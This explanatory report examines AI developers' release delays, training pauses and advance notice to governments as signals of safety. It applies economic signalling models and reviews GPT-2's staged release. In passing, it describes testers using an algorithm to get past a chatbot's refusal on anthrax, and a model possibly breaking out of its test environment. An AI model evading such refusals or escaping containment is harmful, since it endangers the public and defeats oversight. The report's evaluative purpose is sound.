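# Voluntary release delays and advance notice to governments as signals of AI safety

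## What developers delay, whom they notify, and who is meant to be convinced

The few companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, sometimes hold back a model they could already sell, delay training the next one, or brief a government before the public hears of a new capability. They usually present such steps as evidence that they take safety seriously. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both did so more than once in 2026.

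How much a step like this is worth as evidence depends on what the company actually did, and press accounts are often unreliable on that point. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the passage that drew most attention, which said Anthropic had put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Associated Press reported this correctly in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Fortune's headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), referred to a release instead, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026)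 also attached the six weeks to the public launch. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with a different decision from the same essay, a halt to general releases.

### From training to release

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data, and acquires most of its general ability. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and a scoring procedure rewards the attempts that succeed. Staff test the model and start using it for their own work, often before training ends. Finally, the developer releases the model, either by offering it through an app or a paid connection, which the developer can later switch off, or by publishing the weights (the numbers that training produced), which nobody can recall once others have downloaded them.

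A release delay is a decision to make a finished or nearly finished model available later than the developer could. During the delay, outside users, including those who would misuse the model, cannot use it, and the company goes without the revenue it would bring. The delay need not affect the company's own staff, who may go on using the model with its full capabilities.

In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to organisations it has selected. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which went to a group of technology and cybersecurity companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026). In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, to more people or to larger versions of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. The two can be hard to tell apart at the time, because a developer that has chosen its first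 users may not have decided whether to release the model to the public later.

Limits on internal use get less attention and may matter more. AI companies use their newest models to write code, run experiments and help build the next generation, so a model can speed up work on its successor before any customer has seen it. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic's November measures included a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

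A training pause stops or postpones the training of a new model. The stage matters here too. Anthropic's six-week pause applied to pretraining, whereas OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release.

These acts guard against different dangers. Holding back a release reduces the risk that criminals will use the model, but not the risk that a thief will copy the weights or that the model will break out of its test environment while engineers are working on it. OpenAI acknowledged in the same August announcement that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A training pause covers more, since a model that does not yet exist cannot be stolen, misused or lost control of, though the company's existing models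 stay in use. It is also probably the hardest act for outsiders to see. When a company announces that it has "delayed a model", it helps to ask who inside the company can still use it, and for what.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Some of these decisions follow rules the developer wrote for itself in advance. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which capabilities it considers dangerous and which safeguards it will have in place before going further. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stricter safeguards apply.

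OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023 and has thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition of Critical for computer security. A model is Critical if it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, with no human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming model, and then paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown to the framework's requirements.

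OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that the model had reached the dangerous level, which is a more cautious trigger than proof that it had. But OpenAI also ran the internal evaluations, weighed them along with expert assessments, and decided for itself what to do. It can also rewrite the framework, and eleven days after the Astra announcement it said it would do so to extend the rules further into training.

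A framework still gives observers a text, written before a difficult case arose, with which to compare a developer's conduct. According to Amodei, Anthropic delayed training because it had recently decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) than it then met, and no incident had prompted that decision. The new standard and the delay therefore came at about the same time, which leaves outsiders less to compare Anthropic's conduct with.

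### What "we told the government" can mean

Developers also point to their dealings with governments. Advance notice means telling a government about a model or a finding before the public learns of it, and the phrase covers a wide range of contact:

- In a briefing, officials hear what the company chooses to tell them. They can ask questions, but they have little chance of discovering a problem that the company missed or left out.
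- With access, officials can use the model themselves. How much they can learn depends on details that announcements often omit: how many days they get, whether they have the final version, and whether they can switch off the safeguards to see what lies underneath.
- A test with results means that officials, or an outside evaluator, have run experiments and reached findings. It then matters whether the findings arrived before the launch and whether anyone besides the developer gets to read them.
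- Approval means that the release waits for the government's decision.

Access and testing before launch are together called pre-deployment access. A company can truthfully say it "worked with the government" at any of these levels, and a casual reader may well assume the government gave its approval when it was only briefed.

In one variant, private organisations provide embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access like an employee's. According to Johnson, Anthropic has taken in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture on these terms. In principle, such evaluators can see internal use and training decisions, which a test of a finished model does not reveal.

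### The two government testing bodies

The American body has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* covered in October 2026. The order kept the existing legal definition. NIST's pages still use both acronyms, and most of the record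 uses CAISI.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's job is to be the industry's main point of contact in the US government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so to some extent it promotes the industry whose products it tests. Its listed duties do not include approving or blocking a release.

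CAISI's legal basis was weak in mid-2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* urged Congress to write the centre into law so that a hostile administration could not easily abolish it. A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) left whether to give the centre more authority to a study that the Commerce Secretary "may" conduct.

The centre can test a model with downloadable weights without the developer's cooperation, and NIST lists several such assessments of Chinese models. To test an unreleased American model, it needs that cooperation, which its agreements with developers are meant to secure. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

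The British counterpart started as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for having one: developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and only governments could run tests that depend on very sensitive national-security knowledge. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) recorded that ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to mark a focus on serious risks with security implications. In July 2026 the government announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, in a reorganisation set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

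The AI Security Institute describes its work as research, along with developing and testing safeguards. It is not a regulator. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in a London office trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, then turning to a custom algorithm when it refused. Such tests can show that a safeguard fails, but not that no attack would succeed. The developer mostly decides what happens after a bad result.

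### Chosen, requested or required

The meaning of a delay or a briefing also depends on who wanted it. Anthropic chose its training delay, whereas governments ask for things without compelling them. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) more bluntly sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Even when signing is optional, acting at a president's request is different from acting unprompted.

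California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report serious incidents to the state. This gives some legal force to rules that companies write for themselves, though a company may still change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the criteria for "systemic risk", which include a threshold for training computation. Some notice to governments is therefore now compulsory, and a developer that presents required notice as voluntary is overclaiming. Neither law requires a regulator's approval before launch. In November 2026, Amodei asked American lawmakers to mandate testing by the government or licensed third parties, among other things, and he suggested that new legislation could let CAISSI determine when a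 training pause is warranted.

### The audiences

A company that announces a delay is addressing several groups, and they do not all want to know the same thing.

Governments want to know whether they can leave safety to the company or have to legislate. They also want to know what the model can do, so that they can defend against it and perhaps use it. Amodei was clearly trying to convince lawmakers when he presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as a demonstration of its belief in the principles he wanted them to adopt. The public wants to know whether the product is safe and whether its makers are trustworthy, but is least able to find out. Safety researchers outside the companies ask much the same questions with more expertise. Nolan noted that Anthropic made its November announcement amid mounting criticism from the safety research community, which it had once considered its closest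 ally.

Rival developers read the same announcement to judge whether the company has really slowed down, whether to match the delay or use it to overtake, and how strong the unreleased model is. Customers want to know when they will get the model and whether they can rely on it. Investors want to know how much revenue the delay will cost, and whether it reveals a technical problem or a product so powerful that the wait hardly matters. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei published his essay, and they rose on the news.

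Staff, unlike most audiences, can often see whether a pause is real. Recruits cannot, but they care whether it is and have other offers. Amodei wrote that he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

An official can take "This model is too dangerous to release" as a warning, while a potential investor or subscriber can take it as a claim about how good the technology is.

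Three questions therefore apply to any delay or briefing. Is it evidence of concern for safety, meaning that a developer who cared less would have acted differently? Can anyone outside the company check that it happened as described? Does it also promote the company by making it look more capable or more responsible than its rivals?

In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted AI companies to compete on safety, and conceded that its warnings had brought accusations of hype and of trying to capture regulators. On his theory, responsible conduct has to attract recruits and customers, because that leads other companies to copy it. A commercial benefit is therefore part of the plan, and finding one would not prove that the delay was empty. But the same benefit also gives a company with no particular interest in safety a reason to make the same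 announcement.

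## When a delay tells an observer something: the theory of signals

Amodei's plan depends on people rewarding responsible conduct, and economists have studied a problem with such rewards since the 1970s. If customers, recruits or lawmakers favour a company because its conduct suggests some hidden quality, companies without it have a reason to behave the same way. How much an observer can learn from the conduct then depends on which companies find it worthwhile.

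### Spence's job market

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models signaling in hiring. An employer cannot see how productive applicants will be, but can see how much education they have. In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education does not make them more productive, and y units of it cost the less productive workers y in money and effort, but cost the others only y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least t units of education belongs to the more productive group, and so pays those applicants 2 and everyone else 1.

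A less productive worker ends up with 2 − t after getting the education and 1 otherwise, so the education is not worth getting if t is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − t/2, which beats 1 if t is below 2. For any t between 1 and 2, therefore, only the more productive workers get the education, the employer's belief proves correct, and nobody has a reason to change. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. Education here is a costly signal, an act from which observers can infer a person's type because people of the other type would find it too expensive to copy. Observers cannot distinguish the types by an act that has the same cost and the same payoff for everyone, even if it is very expensive.

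Raising t within that range makes productive workers spend more on education without improving the sorting. Similarly, once a delay is long enough that careless developers will not copy it, extra weeks do not make it a stronger signal, though they may still prevent harm. An action can be a signal even if nobody intends it as one. Spence's applicants buy education when it pays, and a developer that holds back a model solely to fix a fault gives observers the same evidence as one that also hopes to impress them.

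Spence also found pooling equilibria, in which education gives employers no information. If employers assume the worst about applicants without a degree, everybody may get one, and employers then pay everybody according to average productivity. Release delays could become uninformative in the same way. If the public came to expect a two-week hold before every launch, and thought any company that skipped it reckless, careless developers would hold their models for two weeks too. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, an early application of signalling theory to AI governance, stressed that a signal's meaning depends on how a community uses it, not just on its literal content.

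### A delay in numbers

Education can bring other benefits, such as enjoyment or status. Spence warned that if these benefits are too large relative to the cost of education, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. Publicity can weaken a delay as a signal in the same way. Suppose a developer that delays loses 10 in revenue and competitive position. A careful developer values the harm avoided at 12, and a careless one at 2.

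| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of harm avoided | 12 | 2 |
| Cost of the delay | −10 | −10 |
| Net result without publicity | +2 | −8 |
| Publicity gain | +9 | +9 |
| Net result with publicity | +11 | +1 |

Without publicity, only the careful developer delays, so an observer who sees a delay knows which kind of company is behind it. Once publicity is worth more than 8, the careless developer delays too. At 9, for example, both delay, and the observer learns nothing about which kind of company each one is. Both lose the same revenue by delaying, and any difference in their behavior comes from how much they mind the harm.

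The cost also has to fall in a suitable range. Without publicity, both developers delay if delaying costs less than 2, and neither does if it costs more than 12. Similarly, in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game model of release timing, a leading developer commits in advance to a holding period, and the best period lies strictly between the shortest and longest possible only if the cost of delay is within a certain range.

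A fixed publicity gain of 9 is the pessimistic case. If the gain comes from a reputation for care, it should shrink as careless developers start delaying too, because a well-informed public would be less impressed. Suppose publicity is worth 9 times the probability the public assigns to the developer being careful, and that this probability starts at 0.5. The careless developer then breaks even when the probability after a delay is 8/9, which is where it settles if careless developers delay one time in eight. A delay would therefore still be good evidence of care. But a gain that comes from the model looking powerful does not shrink in this way. An investor excited by a dangerous model may not mind whether its developer is careless, so careless developers can go on collecting the full 9.

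In practice, careful developers sometimes release at once and careless ones sometimes wait, so a delay is only probabilistic evidence of care. Under Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the prior probability of each type by how often that type delays, then divides the result for careful developers by the sum of the two. For example, an observer might start with a probability of 0.5 that a developer is careful and assume that careful developers delay 80% of the time. If careless developers delay 20% of the time, a delay raises the probability that the developer is careful to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 0.80. If careless developers delay 60% of the time, a delay raises it only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or about 0.57.

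Careful developers behave the same way in both cases. Their delay loses most of its value as evidence because of what other companies do, and they cannot restore that value by explaining themselves better. An immediate release remains fairly informative. When careless developers delay 60% of the time, an immediate release lowers the probability that a developer is careful from 0.5 to 0.33, which is a larger change than the increase produced by a delay.

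What an observer concludes from a delay also depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who gave the developer a 10% chance of being careful would raise that to only about 31% after a delay, even if careless developers rarely delayed. A critic can therefore reasonably remain unconvinced by good evidence.

### A careful developer or a powerful model

A delay can also suggest that the developer has built an unusually capable model, since developers have no safety reason to hold back a weak one. Spence noted that a characteristic can signal one kind of ability and not another. Similarly, a delay may be much better evidence about the model than about the company.

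A delay can be stronger evidence that a model is powerful than that its developer is careful. Suppose half of all developers are careful, half of all new models are powerful, and the two are unrelated. Every developer delays an ordinary model 10% of the time. Careful developers delay a powerful model 90% of the time, and careless ones, who enjoy the attention, do so 60% of the time. After a delay, the probability that the developer is careful is 0.59, while the probability that the model is powerful is 0.88. These figures are invented, but the pattern will appear whenever the model's power affects the decision to delay more than the developer's care does.

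According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities, risks and test results) for Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public. A long account of dangerous abilities lets outsiders judge whether the company had good reason to hold the model back, and also shows them what the company can build.

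*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn defenders about a dangerous capability only once it has verifiable evidence of it. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also reveals the laboratory's progress to a competitor, which may then bring forward its next research investment. This sometimes happens when evidence of the hazard is also strong enough evidence of a competitive threat, even though the warning certifies the danger. Advanced laboratories are hurt most when a competitor speeds up, so they withhold reports more often, although they may have the most to report.

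This gives developers a respectable reason to brief governments privately. In Ding's model, adding a narrower confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce the pursuit that each warning provokes, though the public cannot see what goes through that channel. Voluntary warnings still lower the expected risk in the model, even counting the pursuit they provoke, if the laboratory's only reward for reporting is a lower risk of a shared accident. The model therefore does not support a general case for silence, but this result does not cover a laboratory that also profits from attention.

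### Delays with other causes

Software ships late for ordinary reasons, and a company can describe almost any delay as caution. Delaying an unfinished model loses no sales, because there is nothing to sell yet. Suppose that 30% of launches slip for technical reasons, for careful and careless developers alike, and that companies present every slip as a safety measure. If careful developers would otherwise delay 80% of the time and careless ones 20%, they now appear to delay 86% and 44% of the time. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a delay should put the probability that the developer is careful at 0.66, compared with 0.80 if there were no technical slips.

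A shortage of computing power makes the reason for a delay unclear, and it also reduces what the developer loses by delaying. A developer that cannot serve a new model to all its customers loses little by limiting access. If the cost in the worked example falls from 10 to 5, the careless developer needs a publicity gain of 3 instead of 8 to make delaying worthwhile. Large models tend to need more computing power to run, so a shortage may still accompany a powerful model, but it doesn't show observers how careful the developer is.

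If a government asks for a delay and refusing would bring serious trouble, careful and careless developers will both comply, so compliance mainly shows that the government has leverage. The request itself is some evidence that officials consider the model powerful or dangerous, at least if they have tested it. A company reveals more about its own caution if it agrees when it could have refused without penalty, and more still if it delays before anyone asks.

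A delay may also mean that the developer has found something wrong. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, reported in August that OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run was on hold while the company studied what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "various degrees of misalignment". An observer could reasonably think better of OpenAI's caution and worse of its model.

Several of these causes can operate at once, and the facts needed to distinguish them are mostly internal to the company: whether staff were already using a finished model, whether the company had spare computers, and when officials first called.

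### What a briefing can convey

A briefing may take a company only a few hours of staff time. If officials cannot check it either, it is cheap talk, and they cannot rely on Spence's mechanism to tell honest companies from the rest, but they can still learn something from it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender whose message influences what a receiver does, when the two want somewhat different things. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. Under further assumptions, the closer the two sides' interests, the more informative the message can be. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

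A small example shows why the message has to be vague. Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. An official wants the strictness of the response to equal the danger, and the developer wants it 0.1 lower. If the developer reported exact figures, it would understate them, the official would correct for this, and the developer would understate them further. The most informative message the official can trust is a choice between two statements, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7", to which the official responds with 0.35 and 0.85. A developer whose model sits exactly at 0.7 wants a response of 0.6, midway between the two, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Developers on either side of 0.7 also gain nothing by misreporting. If the developer wanted a response 0.25 lower or more, the official could learn nothing from its statements.

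The admission of high danger is the more precise of the two statements, because it goes against the developer's interest. That changes when the listener might buy the product. In April 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had been briefing federal agencies, state governments and the Five Eyes allies (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) on the capabilities of its new cyber product. A developer doing this may well want some listeners to overrate its product. An official who might become a customer should then discount the impressive claims most heavily.

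Briefings often come with documents, and a company may find it riskier to falsify a document than to lie in conversation. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) analyses communication that combines free talk with a second channel in which misreporting harms the sender. As that harm shrinks, the model approaches pure cheap talk. A written submission therefore adds to a briefing mainly to the extent that someone could detect a false one and penalise the company.

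### When silence is bad news

Sometimes a developer can prove what it reports, for example by letting an official rerun a test. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began the study of such cases in separate 1981 papers. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, they assumed that the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, whereas in cheap talk the sender can claim anything. Their best-known conclusion is that observers should treat silence as bad news when the sender cannot lie.

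Suppose five developers have verified safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest, and observers do not know which developer has which score. If all five stay silent, observers assume the average, 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish their scores. Observers then assume that those still silent average 2, so the developer with 3 publishes, and the developer with 2 follows for the same reason. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the developer with 1 silent, so observers can infer its score.

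The argument requires observers to know that the developer has a result, and publishing that result to have no drawbacks. In frontier AI both conditions often fail. The developer may never have run the test, and publishing the result might help attackers or, as in Ding's model, spur on rivals. When a company says nothing about a model's dangers, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or has no result to report.

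The terms of an outside review can partly restore observers' ability to infer something from a company's silence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible agreement under which the developer may block publication of the evaluators' findings but must still disclose the purpose and dates of their work. Observers would then know that findings probably exist and could press the company to explain why it was withholding them. The paper also considers an arrangement in which the parties conceal even the review's existence, so outsiders would not know that anything was being withheld. Similarly, a company that announces pre-deployment access for government testers and then releases no results invites suspicion, though official secrecy may be the real reason.

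### Four kinds of cost

Developers also make promises about what they will do later, and political scientists have studied promises and threats more closely than Spence did. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make their intentions credible to other states. They sink costs by doing something that is expensive at the time, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically because the public at home would punish them. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon conceded that real leaders do not always behave this way, and found it puzzling that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model sometimes fails in practice.

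Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's distinction combines two questions: whether the sender bears the loss now or later, and whether the loss depends on what the sender does next. The possible answers combine to give four kinds of signal. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Delays and advance notice can belong to any of the four.

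| Kind | When the developer pays | A delay or notice of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise not to release a model until certain safeguards work |
| Sunk costs | Already, whatever it does next | Revenue lost during a hold that has ended |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Revenue lost in each further week of a hold; a standing agreement to give officials test access |
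| Reducible costs | Already, but following through earns some of it back | Misuse filters built during a hold, which make a careful launch cheaper |

CSET's summary defines a costly signal as one whose sender will lose something by backing down. Strictly, that definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which the sender has already incurred and cannot recover whether or not it backs down.

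Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, which according to NDTV lost the company its market lead. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed this delay as an installment cost. Installment costs are weaker signals than sunk costs in one respect, because the sender can stop incurring them. A developer that announces a six-week hold can end it after two, so until the six weeks have passed, observers are partly relying on the developer's promise.

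Safety frameworks are attempts to tie a company's hands, and how tightly they do so depends on their wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had committed to notify a relevant authority if a model needed stronger protections than those of its second safety level. Google DeepMind was only "aiming" to share information with governments about models that reached a critical capability level and posed a material risk to public safety. OpenAI had made no commitment to alert stakeholders if a model reached its Critical level. A company that fails to do what it only aimed to do has broken no promise, so an aim is not much better than cheap talk. Even a firm commitment ties a company's hands only to the extent that breaking or rewriting it would provoke anger.

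Giving officials access to a model before deployment is much riskier for a developer with poor safeguards than for one with good safeguards, because officials could well discover the weaknesses. This comes close to Spence's condition that a signal should be less burdensome for those who have the hidden quality. A delay meets the condition less directly, since a week of lost revenue costs a careless company about as much as a careful one. An observer may therefore learn more from a fairly inexpensive test than from an expensive pause, provided that the testers are competent and a bad result has consequences.

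Real audiences may not respond to cost as the theory predicts. Quek ran online experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read about an imaginary country threatening war over territory and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 when the threat cost nothing, 2.99 when it cost 2 on a scale of 10, and 4.27 when it cost 10. The drop from 3.42 to 2.99 was not statistically significant, but the low-cost signal did no better than the one that cost nothing. Tied hands and installment costs showed the same pattern. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

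Even with no sunk cost, 54% of respondents found the threat credible. The scenario involved war between invented countries, which differs greatly from a product launch, and the ratings measure what people believed, not whether they were right. Still, the results suggest that many people will accept an AI company's statement even when the company gives up nothing to make it, and that a token delay might convince few others.

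### Where the models fit badly

Most of these models have one sender and one audience, but a developer's announcement reaches officials, customers, rivals and investors together, and all their reactions affect whether the delay benefits the developer. Heath thought that OpenAI's August pause would probably have caused a strong market reaction if the company had been publicly traded. Such a reaction could be negative if investors mind the lost revenue, or positive if they see the delay as a hint of a powerful model. An outsider may therefore not know whether publicity hurts or helps the developer.

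Having several audiences can also make a company more honest. If it wants officials to think a model is safe and investors to think it is powerful, it has to choose one account when it makes a public announcement. In separate private briefings, it can tell each group what it wants that group to believe.

Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation for accurate signals. AI companies release models repeatedly, so they can lose observers' trust if they are caught in a deception. But repetition also gives a careless developer a reason to delay minor models and use the resulting trust when it releases a major one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss a version of this problem for states, which they call the power shift problem. A government that meant to use powerful AI against its adversaries could promise restraint, wait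 until it had the technology, and then break its word, because the gain would exceed any penalty. Similarly, a developer's record of restraint with today's models may be weak evidence of what it would do with a model worth many times more.

A run of delays may also be weaker evidence of care than it seems, because companies set policies on delays rather than deciding each one independently. If the decisions were independent, and careful developers delayed 80% of releases and careless ones 20%, two delays in a row would raise the probability that a developer is careful from an initial 0.5 to 0.94. But suppose four-fifths of careful developers always delay, a fifth of careless developers always delay for marketing reasons, and the rest of both groups never do. The probability is then 0.80 after one delay and still 0.80 after ten.

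The standard models also assume that the sender's hidden type stays fixed. Patell and Guest call the failure of this assumption the type shift problem. It fails when new people take charge or when those who stay change their aims. Companies probably have this problem at least as badly as governments do, because executives leave, boards turn over, and a stock market listing brings in new owners. If a quarter of careful developers became careless before their next model, and no careless ones improved, the probability that a developer is careful would fall from 0.80 to 0.60 without any event that observers could see.

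One way around this is to limit what a developer can do, so that less depends on what it wants. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that make it difficult or impossible for a government to carry out the attack that others fear. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is probably to give control over releases to somebody else, such as a regulator or trustees whom management cannot dismiss. A voluntary delay leaves that control with whoever runs the company when the next model is ready.

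## Delays from GPT-2 to 2025 and what followed them

Developers were delaying model releases well before 2026, and the outcomes of the older cases are known. Four are documented well enough to be useful: OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, its GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, Anthropic's first Claude during roughly the same months, and an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent paragraphs. It released a version about a twelfth of the size but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the abuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-wrote it.

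OpenAI admitted from the start that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It promised to say more in six months but set no date for a full release. In an update that May, OpenAI first described the "staged release" for which people now remember GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's later report, counted the February version as the first stage, which makes the process sound more planned than it looked at the time.

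| Released in 2019 | Parameters (the numbers a model learns) | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible they found each model's text. OpenAI said in November that the small increase in score from the third model to the fourth had made it more inclined to release the fourth.

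During the nine months, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues reported that the staff found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but nobody doing it. Those people showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI believed that press coverage of its announcement had prompted the talk, so the warning may have created much of the interest in misuse that the staff found.

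This kind of monitoring could catch amateurs and makers of spam tools, but OpenAI acknowledged that it would probably miss state-backed groups. The company knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also showed that misuse was feasible by training copies of the model on extremist writing and generating synthetic propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. The public had only the smaller versions until November, so the lack of visible misuse is weak evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had released the largest one in February.

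By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five outside groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that training their 1.5-billion-parameter model took about $50,000 of computing, which Google provided, and that the students had no earlier experience in language modelling. The model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that publishing it would help defenders, because such models were then the best tools for recognising machine-written text. OpenAI had also withheld its training data, so the students assembled a substitute. That dataset was still being downloaded nearly 500,000 times a month in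 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

A full-size model was therefore public more than two months before OpenAI released its own. Other developers had published larger models by November, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release. By then the delay did very little to limit access to such models, and its remaining value was as a demonstration.

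### Was GPT-2's delay a publicity stunt?

Four research institutions eventually studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI, but in February OpenAI had given early access to journalists. The Next Web quoted the researcher Matt Gardner, who knew of no researchers who had seen the large model before the announcement and concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained that academics had no access and that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. It also objected to OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a computer-security term for keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, because no manufacturer could issue a fix for fake news.

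VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, was among those who called the decision an irresponsible publicity stunt. In a February 2019 essay, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton pointed out that the big news stories had appeared at the same time as OpenAI's press release. He thought the company had probably orchestrated the coverage, and that any of dozens of laboratories could have produced similar work within a month or two. He also thought OpenAI's staff might have been sincerely worried.

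OpenAI clearly wanted the coverage, and both its February and November announcements ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But it had also said that it wanted a public debate about publication, which needs publicity, so the press campaign fits either motive. The cost of the delay is more informative. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to sell, so it gave up almost no revenue, and a laboratory that cared little about misuse could have done the same.

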